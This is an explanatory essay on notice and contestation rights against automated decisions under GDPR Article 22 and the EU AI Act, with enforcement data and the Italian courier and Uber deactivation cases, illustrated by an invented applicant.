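# Notice and contestation rights as a check on AI decisions about vulnerable people

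## What the rights promise and who may be unable to use them

Notice and contestation rights are legal rights that let a person learn that an organisation has used software to decide something about them, obtain an explanation, have a human look at the case again and challenge the result. In Europe they come mainly from data protection law, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the European Union in May 2018. In the United States they come mostly from due process, the constitutional rule that a public body must give notice and a fair hearing before it takes away something a person has a claim to, such as a welfare benefit. Brazil's 2018 data protection law lets people request a review of automated decisions, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, included a comparable right in its revised data protection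 convention.

All of these rights work best when somebody uses them. Relying on that is reasonable for a bank customer with a lawyer in the family, but much less obviously so for someone who is poor, ill, disabled, very young or new to the country. People in these groups often depend on decisions about benefits, care, asylum or credit that organisations now hand to software.

### A refused application

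Teresa, an invented applicant, is 61, has severe arthritis and applies to her city for help with the rent. The city's program adds up the income on her tax record and compares the total with a limit of €18,000. Her income was €15,200, but the record lists a one-off insurance payment of €4,200 twice, so the total comes to €19,400 and the program rejects her application. The program uses no machine learning, but this is still an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that software produces, whether or not a human formally approves it.

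A proper notice letter would tell Teresa that the city has refused her, that software contributed to the refusal, and how and by when she can challenge it. If the letter tells her only that she was refused, she may never suspect there is anything to challenge.

Even if the letter is a good one, Teresa also needs an explanation of which data the city used, how it used them and why they led to a refusal. The €19,400 figure alone would let her find the mistake at home with a bank statement. If the city tells her only that she does not meet the income criteria, she will probably assume that this is correct.

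Human review means that a person with the authority, information and time to change the outcome examines the case again. An official who opens the same screen, sees the same €19,400 and presses "confirm" has not reviewed the case. Contestation means that Teresa tells the city, and if necessary a regulator, tribunal or court, that the decision is wrong.

She can drop out at any of these points, and a hospital stay or a fear of officials may be enough to make her do so. If she does, the city never learns about the double entry, which may be in the records of everyone who received the same kind of payment.

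### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best known of these rights is Article 22(1) of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This expressly includes profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person. A refused benefit has a legal effect, and a refused loan will usually count as similarly significant. Most of the difficulty in applying the right comes from the word "solely". A decision is solely automated if no human had a real influence on the outcome. How much influence counts as real became a central dispute when Uber drivers went to court over automatic deactivation.

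Lawyers commonly read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, although its wording sounds like a right that somebody has to claim. A practitioner's commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, treats the first paragraph as a ban in principle. So do Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. The difference matters to people who cannot object. Under a prohibition, the organisation breaks the law when it makes the decision, and a regulator can step in, even if the person never objects.

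That reading may not last, because the European Commission has proposed a reform of the GDPR that would shift Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations. An early draft compromise among the national governments left that change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The governments then agreed their position on the wider data package on 21 October 2026, according to the German news site netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*. A final text still needs the European Parliament's agreement.

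The prohibition does not apply when a solely automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards, or when the person has given explicit consent.

Paragraph 3 guarantees at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision, but only under two of the exceptions, contract and consent. Under the third, statute, the safeguards are whatever the statute provides. The Irish Data Protection Commission's public guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, does not distinguish between the three exceptions. It says the safeguards "may include" human intervention, which is too weak for contract and consent but about right for statute. Public authorities rely on statute for decisions about benefits and asylum, and Teresa's city would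 almost certainly do the same. She loses little if national welfare law gives her a decent appeals procedure, as it often does. If it doesn't, Article 22 gives her no list of minimum rights to invoke.

Paragraph 4 also matters to ill and disabled people. Even when a decision falls under one of the exceptions, an organisation may not base it on special categories of data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented or the law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. In either case, the organisation needs suitable safeguards. Disability benefit decisions can hardly be made without health data, so an agency that wanted to automate them fully would also have to meet these conditions.

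Under the GDPR, an organisation that makes solely automated decisions must disclose this when it collects data from a person (Article 13), no later than a month after obtaining the data elsewhere (Article 14), and whenever the person asks (Article 15). Each time, it must also give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The EU's Court of Justice has since clarified in credit cases what "meaningful information about the logic involved" means.

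Teresa receives the Article 13 information with the application form, before any decision, in a privacy statement she has no reason to read. If she makes an Article 15 request after the refusal, the city has a month to answer and may take two more if the request is complex. Her deadline to appeal can easily pass in the meantime.

Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, goes further than Article 22. It lists an explanation of the individual decision among the safeguards, and it applies those safeguards to all three exceptions, including the one for statute. It also states that solely automated decisions with significant effects should not concern children. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves, so this special protection for children depends on how much weight regulators and courts give that sentence.

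### A score with a signature, and a flag

If Teresa's city replaced its income check with a model that scores each application, and an official signed off sixty scores in a morning, would those decisions be solely automated and so fall under Article 22? Wendehorst and Dorffner describe how lawyers used to answer this question. Human involvement took a decision outside Article 22 only if the person had the training and authority to depart from the model's proposal. But on a widespread view, Article 22 no longer applied once the procedure guaranteed an individual check, even if the official nearly always accepted the proposal. That view did not account for automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgment.

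The Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that the automated calculation of a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if a third party, such as a bank, draws heavily on the score when it decides about a contract. The same reasoning arguably applies to a city that calculates its own scores and follows them. It applies less easily to an official who opens the files, thinks about them, and agrees with the model 97 times in 100. The official may be biased toward the model's answer, or the model may be good, and outsiders such as Teresa cannot tell which.

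These rights are even harder to use when the software only flags a case. Suppose it marks Teresa's file as possible fraud, and an investigator asks her for three years of bank statements within ten days. She is in hospital and misses the deadline. The investigator, who has full discretion and no particular view of the software, stops her payments because she failed to cooperate. A human made that decision for a reason unrelated to the flag, but nobody would have asked her for the statements without it.

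Teresa's lawyer, if she had one, could argue that the selection itself affected her in a similarly significant way, especially if the city suspended payments during the inquiry. The city would reply that it may check anybody and that a check is not a decision. Both arguments have some merit, and Article 22 does not explicitly settle the matter. In a narrow class of cases, a ban helps more because it applies even if nobody objects. The EU's 2024 AI Act forbids certain kinds of social scoring. Wendehorst and Dorffner report that the Commission's guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that predicts fraud partly from the nationality or ethnic origin of a recipient's spouse.

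### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act also contains a duty to give notice and a right to explanation, both for the "high-risk" systems listed in its Annex III. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, as well as credit scoring (except to detect financial fraud), health and life insurance pricing, emergency triage, and uses in migration and asylum.

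Under Article 26(11), the deployer (the organisation that uses such a system) must tell people that it is using the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the deployer based its decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights.

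Both provisions cover some cases that Article 22 does not, because they still apply when a human makes the decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner think Article 86 covers any use of a system that is capable of materially influencing the result. But the provisions also miss some cases that Article 22 covers. The Act applies only to software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, so it probably excludes a plain sum and comparison like the one that refused Teresa, while Article 22 covers simple rules as well as machine learning. Article 86 also gives no right to human review, and it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already grant the explanation. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, takes this to mean in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 does not apply at all where the GDPR's right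 to an explanation does.

The notice duty and the right to an explanation now start on different dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. The notice duty is postponed too, because Article 26 is in Section 3. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, "Remedies", as shown on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*. The Omnibus changed neither that article nor the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, likewise stresses that the dates have moved only for individual obligations and certain categories of system. On the text, then, the right to an explanation already has effect.

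As a result, for sixteen months people have a right to an explanation but no matching right to be told that a high-risk system was used. Wendehorst and Dorffner pointed out before the postponement that someone who suspects such a system played a part, but has no proof, can hardly claim anything. They propose that courts read the law as requiring the deployer to explain how it reached the decision whenever there are objective signs of such a system, including its common use in the sector. A deployer could contest that reading.

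There is also room to argue that Article 86 is empty for the moment. It covers systems that are "high-risk", and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. I would not put much weight on that alone

Annex III is a list that anyone can read, and the legislators could have postponed Article 86 by name. Article 111(2) is the more serious obstacle. As amended, it applies the Act to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the Chapter III date only if those systems later undergo significant design changes. Read literally, that clause removes Article 86 from every listed system in use today. For systems meant for public authorities, the backstop is 2 August 2030. Even before the Omnibus passed, critics in Tech Policy Press were complaining about the gap that Article 111 leaves for existing systems.

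The counter-argument is that recital 39 of the Omnibus explains the clause in terms of products, certification and the duties of providers, so a court could hold that the clause does not cover a right belonging to the affected person. Until a court does, a city that scores applicants with a learned model can plausibly tell them to wait until 2030 to use the right.

### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable person is someone whose situation makes harm from a decision more likely or more severe, or makes objecting harder. Lawmakers and regulators have tended to list vulnerable groups. In 2017 guidance on risk assessments, Europe's data protection authorities named children, employees, mentally ill people, asylum seekers, elderly people and patients. They also included any case with an imbalance of power between the person and the organisation, which covers almost everyone who deals with a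 welfare office.

Lists of vulnerable groups are easy for a clerk to apply, since details such as a birth date are simple to check. But they include a retired judge of 75 who will manage without help, and leave out a healthy man of 40 who has just lost his job, his flat and his postal address.

The philosopher Florencia Luna's *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability* (2009), an article on research ethics, argued instead that vulnerability comes in layers, which a person can acquire and shed. These layers arise from the relation between the person and their circumstances. In her example, being a woman is not a vulnerability in itself, but a woman in a country that denies reproductive rights has one layer, and if she is also poor she has another. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Jędrzej Niklas applied the idea to data protection law in *Vulnerable Data Subjects* (2020).

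The layered view fits automated decisions better, because software can add layers of its own. Teresa manages her affairs well in an ordinary month, but she is vulnerable to a refusal that arrives in the week of an operation, in an online account she cannot use with her hands. The layered view is harder to administer, because an agency cannot look up a layer in a register, and an organisation that would rather not notice one can say it had no way of knowing.

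Capacity to object is the practical and legal ability to notice, understand and challenge a decision in time. A young child, or an adult under full guardianship, usually cannot bring a challenge in their own name, and an unconscious patient cannot act at all. They depend on a parent, guardian or proxy to use the right for them, and the right fails if there is no such person or if that person's interests conflict with theirs. For example, a parent under investigation by a child protection agency is not an ideal representative for the child.

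Most people who fail to object are in a different position. The law lets them act, but they lack time between two jobs, money for advice, command of the language, or safety. A migrant with an insecure status may judge, perhaps correctly, that complaining to one authority will lead to a visit from another. Appointing a representative with legal powers would not remove that fear, and a translated letter would not help an infant, so measures that suit one of these situations can be useless in the other.

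### Rights or burdens

Lawyers disagree about how much to expect from individual rights in such conditions. The case for a right to contest starts from the rule of law, which supporters say should let people challenge a decision with serious consequences whether an official or a program made it, and whether a ministry or a company is responsible for it. They also make the practical argument that an audit may reveal that a system refuses too many disabled applicants, but is unlikely to turn up Teresa's insurance payment, which she would spot in a minute. BEUC adds that the right can act as a deterrent, because companies that expect questions have a reason to build systems whose decisions they can defend.

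Defenders of the right to contest AI decisions accept that a challenge is of little use without proper notice and transparency, that reviewers may trust the machine and discount the person who complains, and that serious procedures reduce the savings automation was supposed to bring. Policy proposals in the United States have mostly relied on audits and impact assessments instead. The GDPR combines duties on organisations with rights for individuals.

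In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that most people have too little time, money and expertise to make real use of an explanation. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law appears to empower individuals but in practice leaves them with work they cannot do. They saw more promise in duties on those who build and run the systems, such as impact assessments and certification.

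The sceptics' argument is the more worrying one for vulnerable people, because the burden of contesting decisions isn't spread evenly. If the city corrects only the files of people who complain, the confident pensioner gets her rent support and the frightened one does not, so the right to contest increases the inequality between them. If one complaint instead makes the city correct every record with a double entry, the frightened pensioner benefits too, and much of the sceptics' objection no longer applies. Which of these happens is a question of fact, and the answer can differ between systems.

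### Six conditions

For a right of this kind to stop or correct bad decisions about vulnerable people, six conditions have to hold:

1. The person learns of the decision. A letter to an old address does not achieve this, and neither does a message in an account that the person cannot open.
2. The law covers the decision. An official's signature may take it outside Article 22, and the age of the system may take it outside the AI Act.
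3. The person gets enough information to find the error. For an income check that can be one number. For a model with hundreds of inputs nobody may be able to name the one that mattered.
4. The person can object in time, which includes the time it takes to find an adviser, an interpreter or a guardian. For someone who needs the money for this month's rent, a correct ruling next year comes too late.
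5. The reviewer can change the outcome. That takes authority, access to more than the software's own output, and more than a minute or two per case.
6. A win corrects the system for others, including those who never found out that they had lost anything.

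## How often the right against automated decisions has been enforced

Article 22 has now applied for more than eight years, long enough that regulators' decisions and court rulings should show whether these conditions hold in practice. But no EU body publishes a running count of Article 22 cases, so anyone counting them has to start from collections that lawyers compiled for other purposes, each of which leaves out a good deal.

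### What the collections count

The most useful early collection is *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, published in May 2022 by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank. It covers 19 court rulings and more than 50 enforcement decisions, opinions and guidelines from regulators. These documents came from 18 countries of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the UK, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's institutions.

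That total overstates enforcement, because it includes general guidance, which does not correct any individual decision, and some material older than the GDPR. Even at face value, it averages about one document per country a year over the GDPR's first four years. Twelve of the thirty EEA countries do not appear at all, which may be because they had no cases or because nobody published them.

The review's findings are more encouraging for cases that reached a court or regulator. To decide whether a human had really been involved, enforcers looked at the organisation's structure, reporting lines and staff training. When a system fell short of Article 22's threshold, they often used other parts of the GDPR, for example by requiring organisations to disclose the parameters behind an individual decision or by applying the fairness principle against discrimination. A count restricted to Article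 22 can therefore miss successful challenges to automated decisions.

For the years since 2022, the most complete list of enforcement actions covers only fines. The law firm CMS keeps it as a public database, and its *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) counts 3,062 fines up to 1 March 2026. CMS has the amount, date and recipient for 2,685 of these, 440 more than a year earlier, and these total about €6.11 billion. The true number of fines is probably much higher, because some countries treat publication as a punishment in itself and so publish little, while Spain has had the most published fines for seven years running.

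CMS gives no figure for fines based on Article 22. It groups fines by type of failure, and the most frequent reasons for large ones are a missing legal basis and breaches of the GDPR's general principles. Poor security is another major reason. Any count would also depend on whether it included every fine that mentions Article 22 or only those in which breaching it was the main problem, because a regulator may cite a dozen articles in one decision.

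Still, lawyers usually cite only a handful of fines under Article 22. Three were imposed on Italian delivery firms, a few on German financial companies that used software to refuse credit cards without a proper explanation, and one on Uber. Unless lawyers have overlooked a great many others, Article 22 accounts for a very small share of the number of fines in CMS's total, since even fifty would be less than 2%. Its share by value is much larger because of one case. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links the €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22, and that fine equals about 13% of the value of CMS's total.

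### Annulled fines and unanswered complaints

CMS reports that companies regularly challenge large fines in court, but it publishes no annulment rate for Article 22 or for the GDPR as a whole. Such a rate would again depend on whether it measured the number of fines or their value. In March 2026 Luxembourg's Administrative Court set aside the €746 million fine on Amazon, which is one of thousands of fines but about 12% of their total value, and sent the case back to the regulator. Small fines probably survive more often, because the people fined have little to gain from an appeal.

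The privacy campaign group noyb calculated in January 2025 that, on average, 1.3% of the cases before Europe's data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 had ended in a fine. This is only a rough measure of how complaints end, because authorities also issue reprimands and orders, which the figure does not count, and some complaints end when the organisation hands over what the person wanted. In September 2024 the Court of Justice held that an authority need not use its corrective powers every time it finds a breach, so even a complainant who is right cannot insist on a sanction.

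Measures milder than fines can work. The Dutch data protection authority warned more than 200 websites about misleading cookie banners, and about three quarters changed them, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in the Netherlands* (2026). A database of fines would not include these changes. Agencies may likewise quietly add a human check to automated decisions after a letter from the regulator, but nobody has published figures on how often this happens.

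A fine also does little for the person who complained. In the Netherlands the money goes to the state treasury, and someone who wants compensation has to sue. CMS reports only a handful of successful claims by individuals there, mostly for €250 to €500, with one of €2,500. Few lawyers would take on a contested software case for that amount, and someone who has just lost a benefit can't pay a lawyer in advance. This may change, since Dutch courts are now hearing collective claims worth billions, but those cases concern the business models of large platforms such as TikTok.

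Enforcement is also slow. In February 2022, an Austrian court hearing a dispute about a credit assessment asked the Court of Justice what an explanation of an automated decision has to contain. The Court answered on 27 February 2025. Those three years do not include the proceedings before the referral or after the ruling.

### The Italian delivery firms

Complaints are among the main causes of GDPR enforcement, according to CMS. They often come from employees, people who asked for their data and did not get it, recipients of unwanted marketing, and people who object to surveillance. The Italian cases, the clearest applications of Article 22 to people in precarious work, did not begin with complaints.

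In 2019 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, inspected food delivery companies. Two years later it fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish company Glovo, €2.6 million, and Deliveroo's Italian subsidiary €2.5 million. Foodinho had about 19,000 couriers in the country and Deliveroo about 8,000. Both companies used software to assign orders and decide which couriers could book shifts first. Booking priority came from fairly simple scoring formulas, not machine learning. At Foodinho, customer ratings and work at busy hours raised a courier's score. Couriers with low scores chose last, when the good hours had gone.

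The Garante found that neither company had properly explained the software to its couriers. It also found that neither had given couriers a way to reach a human, give their side and contest the result, as Article 22(3) requires when a company relies on the contract exception. Besides fining the companies, it ordered them to make changes within a few months. Both decisions also cited many other breaches, including excessive data collection and missing risk assessments, so it isn't possible to say how much of either fine was for Article 22.

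Foodinho challenged its fine, and a Milan court annulled it, but Italy's Court of Cassation overturned the annulment in September 2023. By then the Garante had begun a new inquiry into the company. In October 2022 a 26-year-old courier had died in a road accident while working in Florence, and Foodinho then sent him an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. The Garante learned of the message from the press and opened the inquiry on its own initiative. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million.

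The recipient of that message could not object to it, but the regulator acted, and its decision covered the data of more than 35,000 couriers. The case is the best evidence so far that Article 22 can protect people who never use it.

The same case is also evidence of how little the earlier one had achieved. In 2024 the Garante found that Foodinho still used software to score couriers and assign orders without offering human intervention or a way to contest the outcome, the same safeguards the regulator had found missing in 2021. Litigation over the first fine may explain part of the delay, but couriers worked for three years under a system the Garante had already found unlawful. The sixth condition, that a win corrects the system for others, was not met even though the win formally applied to everyone.

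One German case began with a complaint from a bank customer in Berlin. The bank's software had refused the customer a credit card, which the customer found odd because they had a high regular income and a good credit rating. An applicant with a low income and some old debts would have found the same refusal believable. People who expect to be refused have less reason to suspect an error, and they are often the people an error hurts most.

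### Public bodies and vulnerable people

No collection of Article 22 cases shows how many concern vulnerable people. CMS sorts fines by business sector, and nobody systematically records whether the person affected was poor, ill, a child or a recent migrant. The Future of Privacy Forum gives seven kinds of case as examples. Those about facial recognition in schools, the management of platform workers, and the distribution of social benefits clearly involve people whom European regulators regard as vulnerable or as the weaker party.

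Enforcement against public bodies is just as hard to count, partly because the GDPR lets each country decide whether its regulator may fine public authorities. Germany and Austria largely exempt theirs, so if Teresa's city were in Germany, its refusals could not lead to a fine, however unlawful they were. The Netherlands allows such fines, and its regulator has fined the national tax authority. Differences in public-sector fines between these countries therefore mostly reflect differences in their laws.

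CMS describes the public and education sector as a particularly active area of enforcement, but the fines there mostly concern weak security, large data breaches and missing legal bases, with growing attention to biometric systems and digital tools in schools. Security failures also dominate in healthcare. The Dutch regulator has begun random inspections of municipalities to check their registers of data processing, their risk assessments and the independence of their data protection officers. None of these checks would reveal that a benefit program had counted an insurance payment twice. On this evidence, a city would be much more likely to attract a regulator's attention by leaking Teresa's file than by refusing her by mistake.

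Some of the missing cases are probably in other courts. If Teresa appeals, she will most likely do so under welfare law, before a tribunal that decides whether she was entitled to the money. The tribunal may well find the double entry and order the city to pay. She would then have successfully contested an automated decision, and her case would not appear in any data protection database. This is a reason not to conclude too much from the short list of Article 22 cases. But the welfare law route only helps people who appeal, and its cases do not show how many give up.

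### Why the numbers may be low

There would be few cases if organisations mostly obeyed the law, but equally if people rarely complained or regulators rarely followed up. The available evidence does not show how much each of these contributes, but it does rule out treating the small number of cases as a sign that violations are rare.

Some organisations no doubt comply. Others stay outside Article 22 by having an employee approve each result, and only an investigation can show whether that approval involves any real review. Until then, the person affected has no obvious reason to invoke a right against automated decisions.

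Lack of knowledge keeps complaints down too. In an April 2026 survey by the Dutch regulator, nearly two in five people did not know that they had a right to human intervention. To use the right, a person also has to realise that software decided their case, and the survey result does not show how many would. Awareness is probably lower among people whom surveys struggle to reach, such as those who speak little Dutch or have no fixed address, although that is a guess.

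Even people who know that something has gone wrong seldom contact a regulator. In August 2025 a data breach at the Dutch laboratory Clinical Diagnostics affected more than 941,000 participants in the national health screening programme. The Dutch regulator received about 600 complaints, tips and calls about it, CMS reports. That is fewer than one for every 1,500 people affected, even though the breach involved medical data and made national news. People who are refused a benefit lose money at once, which gives them a stronger motive to act, but they receive the refusal alone and without news coverage.

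More than 170 French Uber drivers complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which passed their complaints to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. As a result, the regulator fined Uber €290 million in 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate protection. The fine did not concern automated decisions, but it suggests that a smaller group with an organisation behind it can achieve more than several hundred separate callers.

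Regulators also have to choose which cases to pursue. The Dutch authority is comparatively well funded, with a budget of about €53.5 million in 2026 and 349 full-time staff in 2025, but it supervises every organisation in a country of about 18 million people. According to CMS, it concentrates on large systems and those with a significant effect on society, so problems without broader consequences may have to wait. This is a sensible way to spend limited money, but a faulty benefit system reaches the regulator, if at all, as a letter from a single pensioner, and the problem looks small until somebody checks the other files.

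Inspecting organisations at random and checking a sample of their decisions could show how many violations go unnoticed. Nobody has done this on a large scale. The Italian inspections come closest, and they found the same safeguards missing at Foodinho and Deliveroo, which together had some 27,000 couriers. The Garante chose a sector that already had a reputation for managing workers by software, so the result does not carry over to welfare offices or hospitals. It does show that unlawful automated decisions in food delivery could continue on a large scale, with hardly any record of them, until a regulator inspected the companies.

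### The 2027 action on recruitment

A larger round of checks is coming. The European Data Protection Board, where national authorities coordinate their work, picks one subject each year for a joint enforcement action. The subject for 2026 is transparency, including the duty to inform people about how their data is used. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the Board has chosen automated decision-making in recruitment, including AI tools, for 2027.

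In earlier actions, the participating authorities sent organisations a common questionnaire or opened investigations, and published their findings together. This approach suits recruitment because rejected candidates are badly placed to complain, as they usually receive a standard message and cannot see how the employer treated anyone else. Privacy Track, which sells compliance software, expects the authorities to examine whether a recruiter who can reject a candidate with one click ever has a real reason to disagree with the algorithm.

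The action could produce more findings on Article 22 in a year than complaints have produced in eight. But if the authorities rely on questionnaires and do not ask for logs of how often recruiters overrule the software and how long they spend on each candidate, the result could be a report full of employers' assurances that a human always decides. Either way, the action will produce little evidence about benefits, care or asylum, where the applicant often can't apply somewhere else.

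### The Digital Omnibus

The rule itself may also change. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed reforming the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The proposed Article 22 opens with the conditions under which an organisation may make solely automated decisions. It would still forbid solely automated decisions that don't meet those conditions, even though it is worded as a permission.

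The change to the contract exception is more important. Currently, a company that relies on it must show that a solely automated decision is necessary for the contract. Europe's regulators have read "necessary" narrowly, so the exception does not apply if a less intrusive method would work as well. Under the Commission's proposal, the exception could apply even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) warned that companies could then justify automated decisions in contracts more easily. Lenders, insurers and delivery platforms would benefit most. Teresa's city would not benefit because it relies on statute.

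The national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, left the amendment out of their first compromise draft. Their draft of 21 May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored part of it in recital 38. The recital again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But it also states that a company may rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision, and that the company should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. So by May the governments had rejected the Commission's new framing but were willing to accept its more practical point about the contract exception.

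On 21 October the governments agreed a 179-page negotiating position (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The governments had changed the GDPR part again since May, so the May recital shows the direction they were taking on Article 22 but not necessarily their final wording.

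A less prominent amendment could matter more to people who want to contest a decision. According to Rijo's explainer, most people who discover that software made a decision about them do so by requesting access to their data under Article 15. The May draft would let an organisation refuse such a request as excessive if it can demonstrate that the person has an abusive intention. The draft's examples include requests meant to harm court proceedings or to deliberately burden public authorities.

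Asking for a file in order to appeal is not abuse, and the draft puts the burden of proof on the organisation. It also says that repeated requests are not automatically excessive. But an agency could still raise the objection, and any weeks Teresa spent arguing about her motives would reduce her time to appeal. EDRi recommended a sentence making clear that people do not have to give reasons for a request. The draft is more protective on notice. It would relax the duty to inform people in simple relationships, such as between a craftsman and a client, but not for employers or public authorities.

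The European Parliament still has no position. A joint draft report from its civil liberties and industry committees, published in June 2026, largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since had to deal with more than 1,000 amendments. The civil rights group Liberties sees an unusual reversal of roles, in which the Council is defending the core of the GDPR and the Parliament may be more willing to cut it back. Rudl expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and it can't begin negotiating a final text with the Council until it does.

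The UK has rewritten its version of the rule, and since 5 February 2026 it has permitted significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, with stricter limits where the decision uses special categories of data such as health data. A British benefit claimant whose case involves only income and rent therefore depends more than before on learning of the decision and asking for a human to review it. If British complaints and sanctions stay as rare as they have been under Article 22, that will be a worse sign than equally low numbers in the EU, where the regulator can still treat the decision itself as the breach.

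## Uber's automatic deactivation of drivers

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest fine so far under Article 22. It fined Uber because the company's software blocked drivers' accounts from 2018 to 2022 without a human looking at the case first, and because Uber told drivers too little about this. Uber has appealed. The drivers were working adults who could read a contract and file a complaint, so this should be one of the easier tests of the rights, but it still took about six years.

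### How an account closed

Uber's software tracked how people drove and how passengers rated them. Its fraud signals included unnecessary detours, which raise the fare, and trips that a driver accepted but apparently never meant to complete, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) for Reuters. The software temporarily blocked accounts for suspected fraud or for ratings that fell too low, and if the ratings stayed low, the block became permanent.

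Published accounts of Uber's deactivations describe rules and thresholds, not machine learning. Uber told an Amsterdam appeal court that its fraud software, ERAF, detected fraud with dozens of rules, according to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati. Such rules can make mistakes. A rule that compared the distance driven with the shortest route, for example, would not distinguish a driver who was cheating from one who met a closed road or whose passenger wanted to stop at a cash machine. The driver could easily explain the detour if asked. Ratings are harder to dispute, because a driver cannot show that a passenger gave one star out of impatience with the traffic or dislike of the driver's accent.

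The French data protection authority, the CNIL, worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the blocks were solely automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention", and they affected drivers significantly because a blocked driver can't take rides and earns nothing. Uber could still rate its drivers and remove dishonest ones. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," said Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair.

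Uber points out that drivers can appeal, but a later appeal does not change how the original decision was made. The appeal matters legally only if the company can rely on an exception, such as contractual necessity, because Article 22(3) of the GDPR then requires it to offer human review. Without an exception, the company breaks the law when it automatically deactivates the driver, even if an employee restores the account two days later.

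### One complaint and three fines

The case that led to the fine began in France, where 171 drivers turned to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Ligue filed a collective complaint with the CNIL in 2020 and added to it in 2021. The complaint, which also led to the 2024 fine over data transfers, covered the automatic blocks, the information Uber gave drivers, and the transfer of their data outside the EU. The CNIL forwarded it to the Dutch authority, which opened its investigation in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

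It then dealt with the complaint in parts, fining Uber €10 million over transparency in December 2023 and €290 million over data transfers in July 2024. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' transparency decision, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), faulted Uber for giving drivers its guidance notes only in English and for answering requests for their data in a form that was not easily accessible. A French driver who wanted to know what data Uber held about him therefore had to read explanations in a foreign language before he could argue his case.

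The decision on the blocked accounts is dated 17 August 2026, so the part of the complaint about lost income came last. This is partly understandable, because it is easier to establish that a document exists only in English than that no human took part in thousands of decisions. But a driver who had to pay rent would have wanted the blocked accounts dealt with earlier.

The authority based the latest fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, about €44.5 billion. The fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, and the GDPR allows up to 4%.

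### Uber's defence

Uber calls the fine disproportionate and disputes much of the finding. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently remove those drivers without human review. It contradicts the authority on low ratings, saying that it never automated permanent removals for them. It also says that few drivers were affected, with 126 removed across Europe for low ratings in 2021. *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* (Vimal, 2026) quotes a statement in which Uber says that the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that its present safeguards include human reviews and a chance to appeal.

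About 120,000 people drove for Uber in Europe at the time of the infringements behind the 2023 fine, according to the Dutch authority's statement *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, so 126 removals would be roughly one driver in 950. But the 126 includes only removals for low ratings in one of the five years in the decision. It leaves out drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud, probably the larger group. The authority has not published a total, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site that covers data protection.

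The claim that suspensions are "usually brief" would be more reassuring with a figure for how long they last. A driver who rents a car by the week still pays rent while suspended, and one with no savings may miss a payment after a suspension that Uber would consider short.

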